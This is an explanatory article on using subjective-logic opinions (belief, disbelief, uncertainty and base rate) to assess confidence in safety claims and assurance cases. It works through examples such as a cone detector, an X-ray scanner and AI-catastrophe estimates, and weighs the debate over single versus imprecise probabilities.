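# Representing uncertainty about safety claims with belief, disbelief and uncertainty instead of a single probability

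## What a safety claim is and what the three numbers mean

A safety claim is a true-or-false statement about a system's safety, such as "this detector misses fewer than 5% of cones", where the detector is software that spots traffic cones for a car driving through roadworks. Evidence seldom proves or refutes such a claim outright, so an assessor has to say how strongly the evidence supports it. Assessors usually give a single probability, but they can instead give three numbers that sum to one: belief, for the evidence in favour; disbelief, for the evidence against; and uncertainty, for what the evidence leaves unsettled. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability of the claim before considering any evidence specific to it. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist at the University of Oslo, developed subjective logic, a calculus based on these four numbers. Safety researchers later used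 it to express how much confidence a safety argument deserves.

### Claims, evidence and assurance cases

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines a claim. A claim is a true-false statement that limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty about that value. For the cone detector, the property is the miss rate and the limit is 5%. The evidence might be a test like the one in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026), where a detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a miss rate of about 4.3%. That is slightly under the limit, but the count alone doesn't show how well the test images match real roads.

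A claim like this is usually one part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system satisfies some main claim. When the main claim concerns safety, people also call the assurance case a safety case. *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2016) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular use and setting.

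Duan and colleagues use a backscatter X-ray scanner, like those at airports, as a small example. The main claim is that the makers have eliminated every cause of excess radiation. Two subclaims support it, that the software operates as intended and that the timer interlock operates correctly. The evidence about the software consists of test results and formal verification, a mathematical check of the program against its specification. The evidence about the interlock consists of other test results and a fault tree analysis, which traces how smaller failures could combine into an accident. The argument also depends on the assumption that the makers have identified every cause of excess radiation. If they have overlooked one, both subclaims can be true while the main claim is false.

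The example uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a popular way of drawing assurance cases. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a piece of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. One kind of arrow links a goal to whatever supports it, and another links it to assumptions and other context. The diagram doesn't show how strong the support is. Herd, Kelly and colleagues point out that experts must even judge for themselves whether a goal needs all of its subgoals or only one. A reviewer of the X-ray case therefore still has to decide how far four pieces of evidence justify the top claim. The three numbers record that judgement for each claim.

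### Randomness and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses a die to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can tell which face will land upwards because the roll is random, which risk analysts call aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what is printed on the faces also has epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. Looking at every face removes the ignorance, but the next roll is as random as before.

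Most real questions involve both randomness and ignorance. In Lohn's example, cyber intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, so randomness can dominate, even though attackers' motives and new methods remain partly unknown. Ignorance dominates for a catastrophe caused by AI, because there is no history of repeated events. Safety claims fall all along this range. The cone detector was tested on 2,440 cones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a much harder claim, that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day, which must hold for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

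A single probability doesn't show how confident a person is in it. The tutorial slides *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) compare the chance of heads on a coin flip with the proposition that Oswald killed Kennedy. A person might assign ½ to both but be confident only in the estimate for the coin.

### The triple, the base rate and the opinion

Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, gives these definitions for a claim that is either true or false:

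- Belief, *b*, is the mass of support for the claim's being true.
- Disbelief, *d*, is the mass of support for its being false.
- Uncertainty, *u*, is the mass committed to neither.
- The base rate, *a*, is the probability of the claim in the absence of committed mass.

All four numbers lie between 0 and 1, and *b* + *d* + *u* = 1; the base rate, *a*, is not part of that sum. The first three numbers form the triple, and the triple together with its base rate is called an opinion, written (*b*, *d*, *u*, *a*). "Belief" here means the strength of the evidence in favour of the claim, and that evidence may include expert judgement. Each opinion belongs to a particular assessor, so two assessors can hold different opinions about the same scanner, including different base rates.

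Disbelief in a claim comes only from evidence that the claim is false, so it isn't just one minus belief. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard. The jury's belief in his guilt is 0.8. The other 0.2 is the chance that the witness is unreliable, and it counts as uncertainty because an unreliable accusation is not evidence of innocence. The triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty is therefore (0.8, 0, 0.2). Similarly, if a laboratory may have run its tests badly, doubt about its report moves support from belief to uncertainty and leaves disbelief unchanged.

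Two further quantities follow from an opinion. The projected probability is the single probability that it implies:

P = *b* + *a*·*u*

The formula divides the unsettled mass in the proportion that the base rate gives and adds the claim's portion to belief. Plausibility is the share of the claim that evidence has not ruled out:

plausibility = 1 − *d* = *b* + *u*

Suppose an assessor's triple for the scanner's software claim is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which Duan and colleagues use to illustrate an opinion, and the base rate *a* is 0.5. The projected probability is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the plausibility is 0.9. To get the opinion about the opposite claim, that the software does not operate as intended, the assessor swaps belief with disbelief and replaces *a* with 1 − *a*. The projected probability of that claim is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the two projected probabilities add up to one, as they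 should.

Since *a* lies between 0 and 1, P always lies between belief and plausibility. Lohn warns against treating those two figures, in general, as limits on the true probability, because this reading can fail after an analyst has combined conflicting sources.

### The opinion triangle

Jøsang draws opinions as points in an equilateral triangle. The bottom right corner is full belief (*b* = 1), the bottom left corner is full disbelief (*d* = 1), and the top corner is full uncertainty (*u* = 1). The height of a point above the bottom edge is its uncertainty. Evidence moves the point down, towards the right corner if it supports the claim and towards the left corner if it counts against it.

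On the bottom edge, *u* is zero and the triple reduces to an ordinary probability, where *b* is the probability that the claim is true and *d* the probability that it is false. The triple for a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5, 0), is at the middle of this edge. Jøsang calls opinions there "dogmatic" because reaching the edge by observation would require infinite evidence. He does not call everyone who states a probability dogmatic, because the usual format has no place for uncertainty and readers should assume that some is present.

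The top corner of the triangle is the vacuous opinion, (0, 0, 1), which means there is no evidence either way. Its projected probability equals the base rate, so a base rate of 0.5 gives 0.5, the same as for the fair coin at the middle of the bottom edge. Evidence that splits evenly for and against a claim also belongs low in the triangle, because *u* measures how much evidence is missing, not how much it conflicts. In *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) call missing evidence "vacuity" and conflicting evidence "dissonance".

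The drawing also shows the projected probability, P. The base rate is a point on the bottom edge, which runs from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, and a line joins that point to the top corner. A parallel line through the opinion meets the bottom edge at P. In Jøsang's worked example, the opinion is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6), so P = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

All opinions on the same parallel line have the same projected probability. At a base rate of 0.5, the triples (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.55, 0.15, 0.3) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) all have a projected probability of 0.7. An assessor who reports "70% likely" could hold any of these three opinions.

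### A die with three unseen sides

Lohn's main example combines randomness and ignorance in one triple. One side of a six-sided die has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The claim is that the next roll will show a star. Belief is 1/6 because one side has a star, disbelief is 2/6 because two are blank, and uncertainty is 3/6 because three are unseen. The triple is therefore (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Plausibility is 4/6, the chance of a star if all three unseen sides had one.

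The table shows the same die as more sides become visible, assuming every further side is blank. The projected probabilities use a base rate of ½.

| Sides seen | Triple | Belief | Plausibility | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One star, two blanks | (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 1/6 | 4/6 | 5/12 |
| One star, three blanks | (1/6, 3/6, 2/6) | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| One star, five blanks | (1/6, 5/6, 0) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

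By the last row, nothing about the die remains to be found out, so the triple's uncertainty is zero and belief, plausibility and probability are equal. The outcome is still unpredictable because the roll is random.

With three sides seen, Lohn calculates the probability of a star as belief divided by belief plus disbelief, *b*/(*b* + *d*), which gives 1/3 rather than the table's 5/12. This amounts to assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, a third of which have stars. Setting *a* = 1/3 in *b* + *a*·*u* gives the same answer: 1/6 + 1/3 × 3/6 = 1/3. A note in the brief likens ignorance to a uniform prior of 0.5, but a base rate of 0.5 gives 5/12, so the note is inconsistent with Lohn's formula. The ratio is also undefined for a vacuous opinion, where it is zero divided by zero, whereas *b* + *a*·*u* still returns the base rate.

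### Where the three numbers come from

The idea of leaving some support uncommitted is older than subjective logic. Arthur Dempster proposed a model of upper and lower probabilities in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. With ordinary probability, an analyst must divide all support between a claim and its negation. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the analyst may also assign some of that support, called mass, to "true or false" without saying which. This mass is the uncertainty in the triple, and Shafer's belief and plausibility are the *b* and *b* + *u* defined above.

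Jøsang restated the theory for individual claims in terms of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and added the base rate, which the older theory lacks. An early version dates from 1997. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001) uses the word "opinion" for the representation of a subjective belief.

Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski brought the triangle to assurance cases. They published a method for expert assessment of such arguments in 2008, and in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (2011) they described a version in which the assessor chooses a verdict, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and a level of confidence in that verdict. The verdicts and confidence levels form a grid. At the lowest level, "lack of confidence", the choice of verdict makes no difference, so that row shrinks to a point and the grid becomes Jøsang's triangle, with the vacuous opinion at its tip.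 In their formulas, confidence is *b* + *d* and the verdict is *b*/(*b* + *d*), the ratio that Lohn calls probability. Cyra and Górski use this ratio only to express the balance of evidence for and against the claim, and an assessor always gives it together with the confidence.

*Representing Confidence in Assurance Case Evidence* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) then proposed drawing confidence in an assurance case as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that a probability might take. Jøsang had already shown that each opinion with some uncertainty corresponds to one such curve, wide when *u* is large and narrow when *u* is small. This correspondence lets an assessor turn test counts into a triple.

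## Deciding whether a single probability is enough

Three numbers take more work to produce than one, and the manager or regulator who receives them has to learn to read them. Most people can already read a probability, and one long-established school of statistics holds that a rational person needs nothing else to express uncertainty. Before using three numbers, an assessor should therefore have some reason to expect that they would change what somebody does.

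### What a single number leaves out

Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 0.5 that the software in an airport X-ray scanner operates as intended. That figure alone doesn't help a manager decide what to do next, because it could come from very different opinions. If nobody has tested the software, the opinion is vacuous, (0, 0, 1), and 0.5 is only the base rate. The manager should then order some tests, because even a cheap one could reveal a lot. If testers have studied the software for a year and found equally strong evidence for and against, the opinion is close to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Another test of the same kind would then change little, and the manager would do better to find out why the results conflict or to send the software back for repair.

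A single number also doesn't show how far new evidence could move it. Suppose one cone detector has missed 100 cones out of 2,500 and another has missed 1 out of 25. The obvious estimate of the chance of missing the next cone is 4% for both. If each then misses 5 of the next 25 cones, the estimate for the first rises to 105 in 2,525, or about 4.2%, while the estimate for the second rises to 6 in 50, or 12%, well over the 5% limit in the safety claim.

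A probability also looks the same whether somebody measured it or made it up. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Someone asked for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste could answer 54%, but nothing in the evidence favours 54% over 18% or 91%. Elga still argues that a rational person must have an exact probability.

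Even a number based on real data can be mistaken for a measurement of something else. Most evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, report a single accuracy score. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a score describes performance on a fixed set of questions. Users may bring a quite different mix of tasks, and the score doesn't measure how often the model will fail on those.

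### Keynes, Ellsberg and Aven

John Maynard Keynes raised this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He thought that some probabilities have no numerical value, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* lists among the early sources of the modern alternatives to a single probability. He also separated the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the argument for it, which Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defines as the quantity of relevant evidence in the argument's premises. New relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

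Keynes compared two urns, one containing black and white balls in equal numbers and the other containing them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a black ball is ½ for both urns, but the argument for that figure has more weight when the proportions are known. In a triple, more weight means a smaller *u*. Keynes admitted that he wasn't sure how important weight was, and he gave no rule for acting on it.

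In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg posed the question as a choice between bets. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue".

If the bettor only wants to win as often as possible, no set of single probabilities fits both choices. Preferring a bet on red to a bet on blue means treating red as more probable than blue. A bet on "not red" wins on blue or yellow, and a bet on "not blue" wins on red or yellow. Because yellow wins both bets, preferring "not red" means treating blue as more probable than red, which contradicts the first choice.

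Writing the four bets as triples makes the pattern easier to see. The projected probabilities below use a base rate of ½, which splits the sixty unknown marbles evenly.

| Winning draw | Triple | Belief | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Not blue | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Not red | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who based their choices on P alone would have no preference between red and blue, or between "not blue" and "not red". Belief counts only the marbles that are sure to win, so someone using belief instead would make both of Ellsberg's choices.

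Experimenters have found this pattern many times, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites experiments in which it was rarer than people usually suppose. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested in 2009 that people carry over a habit of suspicion from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet may know something about the odds or be able to change them. On that account, the bettors would still have ordinary probabilities. Even if the explanation is wrong, Ellsberg's result only shows what people choose, and a defender of single probabilities can reply that they choose badly.

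Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk analyst and former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, applied the argument to engineering. Lohn quotes his view that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and that uncertainty should replace it. Aven still lets analysts use probabilities as one way to describe uncertainty. In the method he developed with colleagues such as Roger Flage, the analyst states a probability and then rates the strength of the knowledge behind it. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts agree and the analysts understand the phenomenon well, and weak if, for example, the data are missing or the assumptions are crude simplifications.

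An engineer can apply such a rating without learning new mathematics, which is an advantage over a triple. But the rating counts both scarce data and disagreement among experts as weak knowledge, whereas a triple distinguishes them.

### What a 25% chance of AI catastrophe might mean

Andrew Lohn, whose brief on AI risk is the source of the die with three unseen sides, applies the argument to estimates that policymakers often hear. In one study, a group concerned about AI gave a probability of 0.25 that it would cause an existential catastrophe, while a group of sceptics gave a probability 250 times lower, 0.001.

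Lohn argues that a probability of 0.25 could represent very different states of knowledge. In the triple (0.25, 0.75, 0), the evidence is complete and three quarters of it counts against a catastrophe. In the triple (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), there is hardly any evidence either way. Lohn calculates probability as *b*/(*b* + *d*), which gives 0.25 for both, but the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first triple and 0.997 for the second. A government that heard the 0.997 figure might well spend money on finding out more. With the first triple, there would be nothing more to find out, and the government would need to prepare for a one-in-four chance of disaster.

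Lohn suggests that the concerned group could have had (0.25, 0, 0.75) in mind, meaning that they had some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Their 0.25 would then be a belief rather than a probability, because Lohn's formula converts that triple to a probability of 1.

Mathematically, the two groups could even have the same belief. The sceptics' figure of 0.001 follows from (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5), and the concerned group's 0.25 follows from (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). The groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't think this happened. According to a related study, the concerned group thought it significant that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly, so their beliefs probably differed. The concerned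 group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which suggests that the groups treated ignorance differently, but nobody had asked the questions needed to measure that difference.

Lohn's remedy is to ask two more questions, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Asking them takes little effort, but the answers could be poor. Lohn concedes that experts who have practised stating probabilities may be less accurate when they state belief and plausibility. The example also has a problem. When nearly all the mass is uncertainty, *b*/(*b* + *d*) depends on two tiny numbers. Changing the disbelief in (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) from 0.003 to 0.001 raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, and it is hard to believe that any expert could tell those two values apart. The result also depends on the formula, since *b* + *a*·*u* with a base rate of 0.5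 would give 0.499 for the original triple. That triple shows that the expert knows almost nothing, so a reader should probably ignore the 0.25 calculated from it.

### The case for a single probability

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the classic betting argument for probabilities in the 1930s. Suppose an assessor is willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the scanner's software operates as intended, and 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells the assessor both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, whether or not the software operates as intended. De Finetti proved that people who will buy or sell at their stated prices can avoid a sure loss of this kind only if the prices obey the laws of probability.

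Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, argued for the same conclusion without relying on bets. He imagined a referee who scores people's statements of uncertainty against what happens. Under a wide range of scoring rules, people whose numbers can't be converted into probabilities will score worse than they could have, whatever happens. Lindley concluded that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty and that other methods, including the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, are unnecessary.

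De Finetti's argument has a gap because it assumes that people have one price at which they would either buy or sell. Someone who has seen only three sides of Lohn's die could pay up to 1/6 of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 on a star, and refuse to sell such a ticket for less than 4/6. These two prices are the belief and the plausibility, and the person would not trade at prices between them. The same person would pay up to 2/6 of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no star. Buying both tickets would cost 50 cents and bring in $1 for certain, so nobody could exploit these prices to guarantee the person a loss. The statistician Peter Walley worked out a general theory of such prices in a 1991 book.

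Elga replied that people who decline to trade can miss a sure gain. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. An agent who cares only about money learns that two bets are on the way, one straight after the other, and that no news about H will arrive in between:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Taking both bets wins $5 whatever happens, and refusing both wins nothing, so Elga thinks no rational agent would refuse both. People with a single probability for H never do, because they accept Bet A if the probability is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

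If the agent instead has a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the belief and plausibility given by the triple (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the expected value of Bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5. For Bet B it runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Letting the agent refuse either bet, as seems natural, also lets it refuse both and so give up a certain $5.

One solution is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, which is 0.45 here. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence about H is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is odd that it should justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. This objection applies directly to subjective logic. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. An assessor who bets on the projected probability alone therefore makes the same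 choices as someone with a single probability of 0.45, so the triple has to be useful for something other than betting.

Elga also argues against rules that link one choice to the next. Under one such rule, refusing Bet A narrows the agent's range, so that Bet B then looks attractive. The same rule would make someone who puts on a rain poncho more confident of rain, although the choice of clothing is no evidence about the weather. Under another rule, the agent plans to take Bet B after refusing Bet A and sticks to the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she reaches Bet B, the possible winnings and losses are the same whether or not anyone offered her Bet A earlier, so it is hard to see why she must accept in one case and not in the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that forbids refusing both bets in sequence but permits each refusal on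 its own.

### Replies to Elga

Some defenders of imprecise probabilities accept that a rational person may refuse both bets, as Isaac Levi, a philosopher whom Elga discusses at length, had already said. Others have looked for a rule that avoids this result, and Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that at least one rule does. Under that rule, the agent chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value. An agent with the range 0.1 to 0.8 can look ahead and see that after accepting Bet A, accepting Bet B would guarantee $5, while refusing it would risk an expected loss. After refusing Bet A, the agent would refuse Bet B too, because its worst case is an expected loss of $7.50. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent accepts both bets.

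Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information. This would be awkward for a safety assessor, whose job is to find such information.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue more generally that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss (2014) goes further and treats decisions over time as evidence for imprecise probabilities, because people's intuitions about what is rational in such cases are more complicated than Elga's argument assumes.

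The American philosopher James Joyce argues from evidence instead of choices. In a 2005 paper that Elga quotes, he says that the right response to incomplete or ambiguous evidence is not to assign precise probabilities. The belief state is then the set of all probability functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise view. On Joyce's view, giving 0.5 to a claim that nobody has investigated would mean picking one member of the committee and ignoring the others for no reason.

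Mark Kaplan adds a distinction between being indifferent and being undecided, which a single probability can't capture. Someone who is indifferent between two bets will take whichever one improves by a dollar. Someone who is undecided because the evidence is too thin may remain undecided after the improvement. Kaplan thinks more intelligence wouldn't resolve this indecision, because even a perfectly intelligent person should be imprecise when the evidence is poor. He therefore rejects precision as an ideal in such cases, whereas believers in precise probabilities usually treat it as an ideal to aim for while admitting that real people fall short of it.

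### Probabilities about probabilities

The best defence of ordinary probability is that Bayesians already use more than a single estimate, and much of the case against it overlooks this. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives. A Bayesian who studies the two cone detectors has an estimate of 4% for each and also a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, which is narrow for the detector tested on 2,500 cones and wide for the one tested on 25. The Bayesian can use these distributions to work out in advance how far another 25 cones might move each estimate, and whether the extra test is worth running. Similarly, for Keynes's urns, all the probability is on one composition for the urn with equal numbers and is spread over many for the other. James Joyce himself has pointed out that the amount of evidence behind a probability is reflected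 in how stable it remains as new data come in.

This reply is largely right. For simple claims about rates, the two camps differ little, because an opinion with some uncertainty corresponds to a Beta distribution. The complaint about 0.5 is then about reports that give the average of a distribution but omit the distribution itself.

One of the remaining disagreements is about where the distribution comes from, since an exact distribution over miss rates can be as much of a guess as an exact probability. Lohn objects that analysts have to assume a shape, such as a uniform or bell-shaped curve, which the evidence rarely justifies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the choice of a single prior (the distribution an analyst starts from) "often controversial", so they start from a set of priors and report the range of results.

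However, a set of priors can be too broad to learn from. If it includes every possible prior, some will be so strong that a thousand coin tosses barely change them, and the range of probabilities for heads may stay almost as wide as it was at the start. An analyst who wants to learn from data has to exclude these priors, but the evidence alone doesn't determine how strong a prior must be to be excluded. Subjective logic involves a similar choice, because it fixes how many observations the base rate counts for.

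Another disagreement is about claims that have no underlying rate. A distribution over a detector's miss rate clearly makes sense, because the miss rate is a quantity in the world. But the claim that the X-ray scanner's makers identified every cause of excess radiation is either true or false. An assessor can give that claim a probability of 0.8, but it is less clear what a distribution around 0.8 would describe. A Bayesian can reply that it describes what the assessor might think after further inquiry, or how unsure the assessor is about what the evidence supports. That is a sensible answer, though few people could draw such a distribution for a real assurance case.

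Whether a rational agent must settle on one number when choosing is also still disputed, and Elga's argument that it must is somewhat persuasive. It is a much weaker argument against reporting a triple, because an assessor usually writes for someone else, who will make the decision later and may have other evidence to add. That person can calculate P from an opinion, but couldn't work out the opinion if given only P.

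### When doubt outweighs the claim

Safety engineers often make a claim about a probability and then say how confident they are in the claim. For example, they might be 99% confident that a protection system will fail on fewer than one in a thousand of the occasions when a plant calls on it. Engineers call this rate the probability of failure on demand. Using 0.001 as the failure probability in later calculations ignores the 1% chance that the true rate is 0.001 or higher.

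Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show why this is unsafe. Let *y* be the claimed limit on the failure probability and *x* the doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false. The expert hasn't said anything else, so consider the worst case that fits the statement. If the claim is true, the failure probability is no worse than *y*. If the claim is false, it could be as high as 1, which means that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

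(1 − *x*)·*y* + *x*·1 = *x* + *y* − *x*·*y*

With *y* = 0.001 and *x* = 0.01, this comes to 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. The expert who is 99% confident that the system fails at most once per thousand demands can guarantee only about eleven failures per thousand. Ten of those eleven come from the 1% doubt, so a stricter claim hardly lowers the bound. With 99% confidence in a limit of 0.00001, which is a hundred times stricter, the bound is still just over 0.01.

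Guaranteeing a probability of 0.001 requires doubt smaller than 0.001. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that 99.91% confidence in a limit of 0.0001 would be enough. Guaranteeing 0.00001 would require more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubt that any real expert would claim that much or that anyone would believe an expert who did.

The worst case, in which the system fails every time, is severe, because an expert who doubts a claim seldom thinks that possible. But doubt raises the average failure probability under milder assumptions too. Bloomfield and colleagues also model an expert who considers 0.003 the most likely value, with a distribution that has a long tail towards higher values. The average is 0.004 if the distribution is narrow and 0.01 if it is wide, even though the most likely value is the same. The researchers then asked 12 experts to judge a real design for a nuclear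 safety system. Three had strong doubts. The other nine were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but the average implied by their answers was 0.01.

Evidence from testing lowers the bound quickly. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who is 99% confident in a limit of 0.0005. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand after a run of failure-free tests.

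| Demands without failure | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 |

A single success rules out a system that always fails, and each further success makes high failure rates less credible. The bound never drops below 0.0005, because the expert hasn't said how likely lower values are. An expert who also gives some probability to the software being perfect can justify a lower bound. All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure, so doubt about either assumption is also doubt about the figures.

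Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright support using probability, and their bound is a single probability that can be used in a larger calculation. They object to leaving doubt out of the calculation. A triple would also show whether the 1% is disbelief or uncertainty. If testers have seen signs of a fault, the 1% is disbelief and the engineers should look for the fault. If it stands for tests that nobody has run, it is uncertainty, and testing fifty demands could remove most of it. The bound before testing is 0.01099 in both cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) take a similar view of whole assurance cases. They use probabilities for part of the assessment but deny that any single measurement can express confidence.

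### When one number will do

A single probability is enough when there is plenty of data from the conditions in which people will use the system. Elga gives the example of a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern in the results. The triple for heads on the next toss would be very close to (0.83, 0.17, 0), so it would add nothing useful to the single probability of 0.83. A single probability may also be enough for a component that has worked for years in the same kind of plant.

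A single probability is also enough when someone has to bet on a claim and can't learn more first. An official who must approve or refuse a system today, and can't wait for a test, has to treat the claim as probable enough or not. De Finetti's and Elga's arguments are strongest here. A single probability can be enough even when the evidence is very thin. Elga points out that people know almost nothing about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is clearly the right answer. The opinion is close to vacuous, but no realistic inquiry would change the 50%.

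Most safety decisions are less final than that. The people responsible can usually delay, pay for more tests, restrict where the system operates or ask another team, and to choose among these they need to know how much evidence is missing. This matters most when a system is about to operate in conditions its tests didn't cover. If the 2,440 cones in a detector's test set were all photographed on dry roads in daylight, they are plenty of evidence for a claim about those conditions but very little for a claim about driving in the rain at night. An assessor who gives both claims a probability of 0.7 should also report that the figure for rain at night comes mostly from the base rate.

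## Turning test results and expert judgement into three numbers

An assessor can assign numbers to belief, disbelief and uncertainty by counting test results or by asking people who know the system. Counting is easier to check, because anyone with the test records can repeat it, but many safety claims have no test results to count. With either method, the numbers can easily end up describing a slightly different claim from the one in the assurance case.

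### Counting successes and failures

Suppose that *r* observations favour a claim and *s* observations count against it. Jøsang converts the two counts into a triple as follows:

- *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)
- *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)
- *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)

*W* is the prior weight, the number of observations that the base rate counts for. It is usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim, though an assessor may choose another value. With no observations, *u* is *W*/*W* = 1, which is the vacuous opinion. If *W* is 2, *u* falls to 0.5 after two observations, 0.1 after 18 and 0.01 after 198.

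These formulas give different triples for the two cone detectors that each missed 4% of their cones. The detector that found 24 of 25 cones gets (0.889, 0.037, 0.074), and the one that found 2,400 of 2,500 gets (0.959, 0.040, 0.001). Belief is 24 times disbelief in both triples, but the first has about 90 times as much uncertainty.

The same counts also produce a Beta distribution. Let *p* be the detector's chance of finding any given cone, which nobody knows exactly. The height of the curve at each possible value of *p* is proportional to *p*^(α − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(β − 1), where

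α = *r* + *aW* and β = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*

The average of this curve is α/(α + β), or (*r* + *aW*)/(*r* + *s* + *W*). Splitting that fraction in two gives *b* + *a*·*u*, so the curve's average always equals the opinion's projected probability. With *a* = 0.5, *W* = 2 and no observations, α and β are both 1 and the curve is flat, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely before the test. Herd and Heinemann point out that, with the same *a* and *W*, the average after testing is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

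The conversion also works backwards if *u* is above zero, with *r* = *Wb*/*u* and *s* = *Wd*/*u*. The triple (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for the X-ray scanner's software is equivalent to seven favourable observations and one unfavourable one. This helps to check a triple that an expert has chosen by judgement. In this case, the expert can ask whether their knowledge deserves as much weight as eight tests. Lohn's triple for an AI catastrophe, (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), is equivalent to less than a hundredth of one observation.

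### The next cone and the detector's recall

Herd and Heinemann's detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Dividing 2,334, 106 and the constant 2 by their sum, 2,442, gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of about 0.043 and an uncertainty of about 0.001. With a base rate of 0.5, the matching curve is Beta(2335, 107), which has a narrow peak near 0.956.

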